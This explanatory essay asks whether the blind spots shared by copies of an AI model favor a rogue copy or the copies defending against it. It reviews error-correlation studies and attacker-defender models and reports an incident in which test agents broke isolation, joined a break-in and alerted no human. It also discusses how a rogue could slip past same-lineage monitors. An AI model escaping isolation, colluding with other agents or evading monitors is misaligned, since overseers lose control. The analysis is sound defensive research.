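# Whether AI systems' shared blind spots favor an attacker who needs one or defenders who must cover all

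## What a shared blind spot is and who is searching for it

In AI safety, a shared blind spot is a weakness that many AI systems have in common and do not detect by default. Shared blind spots matter because developers now use AI models to grade other models' answers, review their work and monitor what they do on a company's computers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the usual reasons for using AI to do this checking. People find it harder to catch models' mistakes as the models improve, and expert reviewers are slow and expensive.

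Some people expect this checking to grow into a defense against AI systems that turn on the people they work for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, working separately or together. Amodei is describing capacity rather than a defense, but numbers like these make the defense look strong, because a copy that went wrong would have to get past all the others.

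Outnumbering an attacker helps only if the checkers fail independently. Suppose each of three checkers misses one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and two of the three checkers add nothing. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, calls this failure "monoculture collapse". It says operators have trouble spotting the failure because checkers that share a flaw all agree confidently, which looks the same from the outside as being right.

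A *rogue* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not want, and that other systems are assigned to stop. *Defending copies* are AI systems of the same model or lineage as the rogue that still work for people, and that people use against it. *Lineage* is what two systems share in their weights (the numbers set by training), training data, architecture or training methods. Two copies of one model share all of these, and two companies' models can also share a good deal because both learned from much of the same public text.

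A *weakness* is any flaw, in an AI system or in something it guards, that an attacker could use. *Search* is deliberate effort to find weaknesses by reasoning, testing or optimization (automated trial and improvement). *Coverage* is the share of all weaknesses that the defenders have found and closed. If defenders have closed 97 weaknesses out of 100, they have 97 percent coverage, and the rogue has three left to look for. In practice nobody knows the total, so coverage is useful mainly for thinking about the problem, and nobody can report an actual figure for it.

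### Three places where a flaw can sit

People arguing about this subject misunderstand each other when one is thinking of a bug in a server and the other of a bug in the AI system used as a guard.

One kind of shared blind spot is a flaw in the defending copies of a model. Some message or situation might lead a copy to misjudge what it sees or to drop its task. Every copy runs on the same weights, so whatever fools one will probably fool the others. Fixing such a flaw usually means changing the model, for instance by training it further.

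A bug in a program, or a bank payment procedure that lets clerks approve their own transfers, is a flaw in what the AI copies guard, not in the copies themselves. The copies have only failed to find it so far. Once they find it, someone can patch the program or rewrite the procedure without changing the AI.

Copies can also share flaws in how they search, and the rogue has them too. For example, a model might habitually test only the parts of a program that resemble its training data. Its defending copies will miss bugs in the other parts, but a rogue of the same lineage will tend to skip those parts as well. A bad search habit is therefore most dangerous when the attacker is from outside that lineage or has some reason to break the habit.

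Most measurements of how well AI systems find weaknesses concern the things they guard, especially software, because it is usually clear whether an attack on software worked. These measurements are evidence about flaws in the copies themselves only by analogy. A model can take a program apart and run it a thousand times, but success at that may be a poor guide to whether it can find a fault in its own judgment.

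Studies of shared error record AI systems' wrong answers to questions. These answers give some evidence of what the systems overlook together, but none of the studies involved an attack.

### How alike the errors are

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) provides an example of shared errors. It tested four language models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. Anyone who trusted the models' unanimous answers would have accepted those 172 errors as fact. The count alone does not show that the models err alike more often than chance would predict, because each item had only one possible wrong answer, and any models that got it wrong had to give the same one.

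*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. The data came from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picking. The match rate was higher than random picking would give for 97.5 percent of pairs on the first leaderboard and every pair on the second. Random picking is an easy baseline to beat, though, since some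 wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models matched most often. Having the same developer raised the match rate by two to seven percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by nearly eight. Even after they controlled for these factors, the more accurate both models were, the more often their errors coincided. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. So an outsider cannot always tell from publicly stated connections which systems will fail together.

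The link with accuracy needs careful handling, because accurate models have less room to disagree. Goel and colleagues built a measure to deal with this, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice, so models whose top choices differ only because of a near tie don't count as disagreeing completely. Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options. By chance they would agree on a right answer 81 percent of the time and on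 a wrong one about 0.3 percent of the time, or 81.3 percent in all. If they actually agree 95 percent of the time, their similarity is the 13.7 points above chance divided by the 18.7 points possible, or about 0.73. A score of 0 means that the two agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers, so that the result could not come from one company building new models out of old ones. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

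They also tested models as graders, a role closer to that of a defending copy. Nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjustment for the marked models' actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a more capable Llama model only 67 percent. This bias works against a defense that relies on copies, since copies are the graders that most resemble the rogue. However, the test only covered exam answers, and a grader that accepts a wrong answer may not accept a hostile act.

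All of those models are old by now. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar check on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from three companies. Each had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs, and each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and the three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express what that costs, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective number of judges:

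effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the actual number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For n = 3 and ρ = 0.56 the answer is 1.4. The formula also shows what happens when an operator simply adds more of the same. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a million judges would count as fewer than two. (The figure describes how much independent information the votes carry. It does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.)

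Using models from several companies did not help much in that test, because leading models from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of three models from Google alone. Adding five weaker, small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, because their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

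Defending copies are more similar to one another than any two companies' models are, and the best available figure for their similarity comes from small models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors correlated at 0.59 between two different models and at 0.91 between two runs of the same model. In the formula above, a correlation of 0.91 would make thirty runs equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging would cancel the random variation between runs of one model, but not the error that every run shared. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but an audit found too few of them to account for the result.

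Forecasting errors also correlated strongly between companies' models in one study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. These errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these figures with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

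That conclusion is too strong. The two errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, which by itself raises the correlation. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer roughly 50 percent to every question, with small random variation, would both be about 50 percentage points too high whenever the answer is no and about 50 too low whenever it is yes. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly even though they share no mistaken belief. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

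The pattern has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a cluster of models in which all 28 pairs had error patterns correlated above 0.85. Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, were outside it, correlating at only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models always err more alike. Spiro's figure for older models from the same two companies was 0.74, so how similar two models' errors are evidently depends a great deal on the task and how similarity is measured.

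Together, the studies are strong evidence that AI checkers do not fail independently, and copies of one model are probably the worst case. They are less informative about a contest between attackers and defenders, because they describe what models get wrong by default, on questions that were not chosen to fool them. They leave open whether separate searches by the same AI find the same weaknesses, and whether a copy can find its own flaws when it tries.

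### Copies that are inclined to do the same thing

Copies of a model share inclinations as well as errors, and a defense by copies also depends on their willingness to act against one another. An incident during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 bears on that willingness. The test used tens of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Some 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 later joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Of the 533 agents active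 on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. The investigators found one agent that declined altogether and none that alerted a human.

These agents had not been assigned to guard anything, so the incident did not test how well copies of a model defend. The 1,200 were also not a representative sample. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Common lineage is only one possible explanation for why so many joined. Agents also read one another's messages, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson still recommends that the systems that monitor AI agents come from a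 different model family.

The investigation's records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents. They never caught it lying, but they found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

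A rogue AI and the copies people use to defend against it start with many of the same weaknesses and probably look for them in similar ways. Does that favor the rogue, which needs only one unfixed weakness, or the defending copies, which could have found it first?

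## The case that shared blind spots favor the attacker

The argument that the rogue has the advantage comes from computer security. Applied to a rogue AI system and the copies that people use against it, it has five premises:

1. The rogue needs only one weakness that the defenders have left open.
2. The rogue chooses where to look, when to act and what to aim for.
3. A weakness that works on one copy works on all of them.
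4. The defenders must close every weakness, because they do not know which one the rogue will find.
5. Copies cannot see some of their weaknesses from the inside, so adding more copies does not help.

If all of these are true, a rogue AI would probably succeed against defenders with far more copies and computing time.

### What supports the premises

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects arguments for both sides of the security debate and finds that scholars lean toward the attacker without agreeing on it. An attacker can keep trying, and a failure costs little unless it reveals the attacker's methods. Even so, "one weakness" usually means one complete route. An intruder may have to pass a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and then send data out unnoticed, and each step may need its own flaw. Sometimes a single flaw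 is enough, as with Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read other people's private information on many websites. (Some versions of the argument also hold that success in one domain, such as hacking, would be enough for a rogue to win outright.)

The attacker also picks the target, the moment and the goal. A criminal can choose the hospital with the worst defenses, and an intruder inside a network can steal data or trip a circuit breaker, whichever is easier. Defenders have to guard against all of these possibilities at once.

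There is direct evidence that models with a common background are vulnerable to the same attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. Each attack was an altered version of a harmful request, and a model counted as compromised when a classifier judged its response harmful. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4 attacks. The researchers then trained all eight on the outputs of one model, DeepSeek-R1, and the average fell to 4.1. Further training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 3.8. In a less varied group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the averages at the same three stages were 3.3, 3.1 and 1.7. The search used to find the attacks can miss ones that work on more models, so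 the true averages may be lower.

Models can also become easier to attack as a group without becoming much easier to attack individually. In a third group, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs meant that 15 percent fewer attacks were needed to compromise 85 percent of the group, while the models' individual resistance fell by only about 5 percent.

Identical copies are the extreme case. If they all receive the same input and always give their most probable output, an attack that works on one works on all, so an attacker needs only one. Real copies have different tasks and conversation histories, and their outputs are partly random, so an attack might work on most of them rather than all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar danger on a larger scale, where a single flaw in a model that many industries rely on can cause failures in all of them.

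However, a rogue AI of the same lineage has the same flaw as every other copy. Lohn notes that AI systems on both sides tend to be open to the same kinds of manipulation, and that it is unclear which side this helps. Defenders could in principle exploit the flaw in the rogue. The rogue may still have the advantage, because a guard has to read whatever it is guarding against, while a rogue can often avoid reading what the defenders send.

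The premise about weaknesses that copies cannot see has less evidence behind it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one family of models writes, defends and tests. A model tends to write the kind of flaw that looks normal to it, and it is therefore also inclined not to flag that flaw when checking. Ghanem expresses the cost of this as follows:

chance of an undetected flaw = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

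The covariance is positive if the writer's flaws and the checker's misses tend to occur in the same situations. Suppose a model writes a flaw half the time in one-tenth of situations and never in the rest, and a checker misses half of all flaws in one-tenth of situations and none in the rest. Each rate averages 5 percent. Undetected flaws occur 0.25 percent of the time if the two sets of situations are unrelated, but 2.5 percent of the time, ten times as often, if they are the same. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models fail together across writing, defending and testing, because nobody has measured all three.

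A theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) implies that only monitors that observe in different ways can catch what every copy misses, which is close to true by definition. The theorem does not establish whether real copies have blind spots that they could not find by deliberate searching. Even if they do, a rogue copy shares those blind spots, so to find one it needs a way of looking that the other copies lack or do not use.

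### Paddy and Brian

Finding one weakness is much easier than finding all of them. In *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) imagine a program with 20 errors. Each person who examines it has a 1 percent chance of finding each error and finds at most one, so their chance of finding any error is 20 percent. Seven attackers are enough for a 75 percent chance of finding at least one error, but it takes 424 defenders to have the same chance of finding all 20. Those defenders would find errors about 85 times in total, and at least 65 of those would be repeats.

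Requiring defenders to find every error is too strict, as Härtig and colleagues go on to argue, because the defenders only need to find each error before the attackers do. An older example already allows for this. It comes from Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*. (This is the Cambridge security researcher, not the Anderson who wrote about the OpenAI incident.)

Ross Anderson imagines a large program, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs. Finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

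With a million bugs present, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy can expect to find one in a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year, and so has a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high given Anderson's assumptions. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's 10,000,000 hours of testing would find about 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the million. His chance of having found Paddy's bug is therefore also about 1 percent, which makes Anderson's case stronger than the published figures suggest.

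A formula from Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, gives the same result. If each hour of random testing has a chance E of revealing a bug, then the chance that the bug is still unknown after t hours is e^(−E × t). Here E is one in a billion and t is 10,000,000 hours, so Brian's chance of having found Paddy's bug is

1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1 percent

Under the same formula, Brian would need about 690 million hours of testing for a 50 percent chance of already having found Paddy's bug. A 99 percent chance would take 4.6 billion hours, or 4.6 million for each hour that Paddy spends. Waiting does not help Brian. After ten years at the original rates, he has roughly a 10 percent chance of having found any given bug, but Paddy has about ten bugs by then, and the chance that Brian has found all ten is less than one in ten billion.

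One can replace Brian with a company that gives its defending copies 10,000 times as much computing time as a rogue can obtain. On these assumptions, the rogue would almost certainly find a weakness that the company had not already found.

Anderson considers three things that might help Brian. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100 times as many hours to find one, which he might get by recruiting volunteers, but the chance that Brian has found the same bug would still be 1 percent. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs together, as a new compiler could do for a whole class of memory errors. Third, the part of the system that matters for security might be small enough to search completely. The second and third would help Brian because they would reduce the number of separate weaknesses. However, Anderson did not expect software companies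 to keep the critical part small, since doing so would make it harder to write applications for their platforms.

The result also depends on a condition that Anderson states almost in passing, that "different testers find different bugs." Brian's 10,000 bugs are a random sample of the million, and Paddy's one bug is a separate random draw. If both men instead worked through the program in the same order, Brian would find Paddy's bug within the first hour of the year, because he completes more than 1,000 hours of testing every calendar hour. With the same program and budgets, Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug is either 1 percent or close to 100 percent, depending on whether the two searches are independent.

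Anderson's condition fits experience with human testers. Brady and colleagues report that when one team has tested a program until it seems reliable, a new tester often finds important bugs quickly. But human testers differ in skills and habits much more than two copies of one model do.

Because Paddy tests at random, this example does not rely on the premise that attackers choose where to look. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, compares attackers to bandits who can gather to rob any one bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. But the same paper argues against this comparison that if bugs are scattered at random, concentrating on one part of a program is no more productive than searching all of it. Choosing where to look helps attackers when the defenders have searched some places harder than others. Anderson's example is the smartcard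 software in Linux, which few volunteers care to test but a hostile government might study closely. Copies of one model could easily neglect the same places, but a rogue model of the same lineage would benefit only if it searched the places the others neglect.

### A thousand methods against a million

Lohn applies similar reasoning to AI. In Lohn's example, a strong defending AI has identified a million likely methods of attack and blocked them all, while a weaker attacking AI can think of only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker can get in.

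How often that happens depends on the defenders' coverage. Suppose that they have closed each of the attacker's methods with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that they have closed all 1,000 is then that probability multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

| Chance that defenders have closed any one method | Chance that they have closed all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
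| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Covering 99 percent of methods gives the defender almost no protection here. Lohn does not give the total number of methods, and the defender's million means little without it. If a million is 99 percent of the total, about 10,000 methods remain open. If it is 99.99 percent, only about 100 remain open, but an attacker with a thousand random tries still gets in one time in ten.

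The calculation rests on two assumptions that favor the attacker. The first is that one open method is enough. Lohn points out that a campaign may need several, and that failed attempts may show the defenders what the attacker knows. If an attack had three stages, each with its own thousand candidate methods and 99.9 percent coverage, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 63 percent to 25 percent. The second assumption is that the thousand methods are independent. If they were variations on ten ideas, and the defenders had either closed or missed each idea as a whole, 99 percent coverage would keep the attacker out 90 percent of the time.

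Lohn then describes an alternative in which the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, and more. The number of attempts no longer matters, because the defender has already blocked every method the attacker thinks of. To succeed, the attacker would have to be at least as capable as the defender. Lohn does not say which case is more realistic. A rogue AI and the copies defending against it start with equal ability, so if their discoveries overlapped this completely, the advantage would go to whichever side had searched more, usually the defenders.

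### Why a low error rate gives little protection against a search

People often judge a system by how rarely it fails, which is reasonable when failures come at random. If a flaw shows up in one of every million random cases, an ordinary user will probably never meet it. An attacker who tries a thousand cases a second can get through a million in less than 17 minutes, with a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw. The attacker can then reuse the case that triggered it, and the system may fail every time. An error rate is an average over the cases that people happen to test, and an attacker can choose cases differently.

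Ross Anderson and Roger Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, distinguish Murphy's computer, which fails by accident, from Satan's computer, which an opponent controls and causes to give subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Their examples are protocols, short exchanges of messages that let two parties confirm each other's identity or agree on a secret key. A three-message protocol that Needham had helped to design had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for seventeen years. If Alice starts the exchange with a dishonest party, Charlie, he can pass her messages on to Bob and use her replies to convince Bob that he is Alice. Random faults in the network would almost never produce that sequence of messages, so finding the flaw required someone to ask what a dishonest participant could do.

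Programs written by AI have similarly rare flaws. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of the same missile-defense program. Forty-eight versions passed 200 initial random tests, and the researchers then ran each on a million more. The average version failed 387 times, or about once in 2,600 tests. A small number of recurring bugs accounted for the failures. Someone who knew which inputs triggered one of those bugs could probably make the program fail at will.

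Ron and colleagues also grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote on each answer. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no failures in the million tests. Such a trio probably fails on fewer than three in a million random inputs, which is a real gain in reliability. But that rate is very weak evidence of how the trio would perform on inputs an opponent has chosen.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same gap in groups of programs that recognize handwritten digits. The groups were right 98 to 99 percent of the time on average, but small, deliberate changes to the images fooled them. Go programs far stronger than any human have also lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

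All this counts against defenders who rely on average performance, but not against those who search for flaws as an attacker would. They may still search less well than real attackers. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, remarks that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release. Anderson attributes this to hostility, which affects how hard people try. The gap may be smaller for AI systems, because a developer can instruct a copy used for defense to attack.

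### What the argument assumes about independence

In the same work, Anderson lists the assumptions behind this kind of statistics. There must be enough bugs for averages to be meaningful. The bugs must be independent and equally hard to find, testers must come across them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it is found. Anderson supports treating vulnerabilities as independent by citing Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which dates from a time when people did the searching.

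When weaknesses are related, either side may gain. Many of the flaws reported in operating systems were once of a single type, the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. At first this probably helped attackers, who could bombard programs with unsuitable inputs and watch for failures. Later it helped defenders, who built tools against the whole class. Defenders fared worse with the specialized processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders examined these processors for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

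The argument that shared blind spots favor a rogue copy of an AI model assumes that the copies are alike enough for one attack to work on all of them. It also assumes that the rogue searches for weaknesses differently from the other copies, or they would already have found the one it exploits. Both assumptions can hold because identical weights determine how a copy responds to a given input, but which inputs it tries also depends on its instructions, its tools and chance.

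A more serious difficulty is that if chance and instructions are enough to send copies in different directions, the defending copies will also differ from one another. Each additional copy will then find something new, contrary to the premise that adding copies does not help. The argument works only if the defending copies mostly repeat one another's searches while the rogue searches differently. That requires some specific difference between the rogue and the rest, such as its aims, its later training or what it knows.

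Real searches probably fall between complete independence and complete overlap. Ron and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how work by AI systems can partly overlap. Two or more of its programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent, yet most groups of three programs still outvoted every individual failure. However, the experiment measured failures in finished programs rather than the results of searches for weaknesses.

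Even substantial overlap between the two searches can leave Brian unlikely to have found all of Paddy's bugs. Suppose Brian's team would have found half of Paddy's bugs anyway because it searches the same way, and Brian still has his original 1 percent chance of having found each of the others. His chance of having any one of Paddy's bugs rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But if Paddy has ten bugs, and overlap on each is independent of overlap on the others, the chance that Brian has all ten is only about 0.1 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the two searches would have to overlap on 99 percent of what Paddy finds.

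## The case that defending copies could find the weakness first

The reply to this argument starts from what a rogue and its defending copies have in common. They run on the same weights, so at the outset they have the same abilities, and whatever one of them can work out, another can work out too. That puts the attacker's case in a dilemma:

- If the rogue can find a weakness, a defending copy can find it too, and people can close it before the rogue uses it.
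- If no copy can find a weakness, the rogue cannot find it either, so it cannot plan an attack around it.

On this view, the only weaknesses that matter are those that copies can find, and the defenders can search for them much harder than the rogue copy can.

If copies cannot see some of their weaknesses from the inside, a rogue copy should not be able to see them either, unless something sets it apart from the others. That difference could be later training, extra knowledge, or having planted the weakness itself.

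Defending copies that can find a weakness won't necessarily find it before the rogue does, though. Suppose one search in a hundred would turn up a particular weakness. Either a defending copy or the rogue could find it, and the rogue may get lucky first.

A rogue might also benefit from a weakness it never found. If a model treats a certain way of moving files as normal, its copies won't flag it when they work as monitors. A rogue of the same lineage may move files that way because it also treats that as normal, and so get past the monitors. This is close to Ghanem's worry about software that one family of models both writes and checks. In such cases the second half of the dilemma gives no protection, because the rogue's habits match the monitors' oversights without any search.

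### What the defenders have that the rogue lacks

Most versions of the reply add that the defenders have more computing power to search with. A company can assign entire data centers to its defending copies, while a rogue AI has to steal, buy or hide whatever computing time it uses. Lohn's survey also lists nine arguments that defense has the advantage in cyber conflict, one of which is that defenders outnumber attackers.

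That advantage depends on how the company uses its computers. Most copies of a commercial model will be doing paid work, and a developer that uses 1 percent of its computing time to look for weaknesses has 1 percent of the advantage it would have if it used all of it. A rogue AI may use nearly all of its computing time for the attack.

The defenders can also start earlier. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Such a lead may not last long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep hostile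 actors from getting these abilities.

A staged release gives defenders a lead over outsiders who are waiting for a similar model, but not over a copy that goes wrong inside the company before the release. Most of the agents that took part in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal research model. To stay ahead of such a copy, a developer would have to use each new model to search for weaknesses before giving it any other work, or rely on what earlier models had already found.

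Another advantage is that a developer can let defending copies study the model's weights and internal activity. With the weights, a searcher can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest toward a mistake, which is far more efficient than guessing. A rogue that runs on the company's servers usually cannot read its own weights, but one that has stolen them can do the same analysis as the defenders.

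Finally, the defenders can test openly. They can build a full replica of a network, attack it a million times, record every failure and pass the results to the next copy. A rogue has to conceal its work, and each failed attempt on a live system may give it away. Lohn's list includes the related points that attacks take time and that attackers lack legitimacy. It also includes defenders' choice of terrain, since whoever runs a network can remove a program that is too hard to secure. But the need for secrecy hardly hinders the rogue when the target is software that anyone can download, because it can attack its own copy in private for as long as it likes.

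### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Christiano gives a more general version of the reply. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep about 99 percent of the total.

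This argument depends on the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain the group about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

The name comes from game theory. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won in a game such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof does not show how the first player should play. Christiano's assumption is likewise about which strategies exist. It does not mean that people could wait to see what an AI does and then imitate it, which would be useless against an opponent that plans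 to strike first.

Defenders seem able to search for weaknesses just as an attacker does. If a rogue could profit from spending 1,000 hours looking for bugs in a payment system, defending copies could spend the same 1,000 hours on it, or 99 times as many. But the defenders have to repair the bugs they find, while the rogue exploits them, so the two searches are comparable only if repair is about as quick and reliable as attack.

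Christiano lists a number of ways in which the assumption could fail, and several of them matter for a contest between copies:

- Alignment may be too hard. If people cannot get an AI system to work for them as well as a rogue works for itself, they cannot copy strategies that depend on the rogue's thinking.
- Humans are fragile. A rogue could threaten to release a plague, and people may have no threat of the same kind to make in return.
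- A rogue may be more reckless, accepting a risk of general disaster that people would not.
- People can be persuaded or manipulated, and a rogue may find it easier to do this than its opponents do.
- People care about things other than long-run influence, so they spend resources on the present that a rogue would invest. Christiano expects this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

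In the discussion below the essay, Christiano adds that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raises the further difficulty that people may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy, so their mistakes would hold back an AI system that defers to their judgment. Christiano replies that a well-designed system would get its estimate of which resources are useful from an AI at least as well informed as the unaligned ones, while leaving people in control. Whether or not that works in general, Dai's point applies to defending copies. A copy might find a weakness that its operators do not understand or do not believe in, and the weakness would go unrepaired if the copy needed their approval to fix it.

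Dai also objects to the word "assumption", because the practical proposal seems to be that people should try to make it true. Christiano agrees that this goal needs a better name, and explains that the essay describes something one might assume for the sake of argument. The essay therefore offers a way to look for asymmetries between a rogue and its opponents, but no independent reason to expect the defenders to win.

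### When more searching helps the defenders

A simple model connects this reply with the case for the attacker. It comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, who ask what happens to the balance between attack and defense when both sides increase their efforts. For software, they count *zero days*, which are vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defenders have not. The expected number is

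E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

Here N is the total number of vulnerabilities, A is the attacker's effort and D is the defenders' effort. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, and the minimums cap the number each side can find at N. The first factor is the number the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defenders have missed.

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

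| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Share the defenders have missed | Attacker's expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search harder, the attacker benefits at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same weaknesses. The defenders benefit once they have found more than half of the weaknesses, because fewer and fewer remain that only the attacker could have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive", and compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good if the enemy can march around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

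Paddy and Brian are at the start of this curve. With a million bugs, of which Brian has found 10,000, the formula gives Paddy 0.99 zero days for each bug he finds. Rescorla argued that defensive searching hardly reduces the attacker's supply of vulnerabilities, because attackers are unlikely to rediscover what defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe regard their model as consistent with that claim when both sides search little, as at the start of the curve, but not when they search a great deal.

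Giving the defenders more resources than the attacker lowers the whole curve. If they find ten vulnerabilities for each one the attacker finds, the expected number that only the attacker has found peaks at 0.25 instead of 2.5. The peak still comes when the defenders have found half the total.

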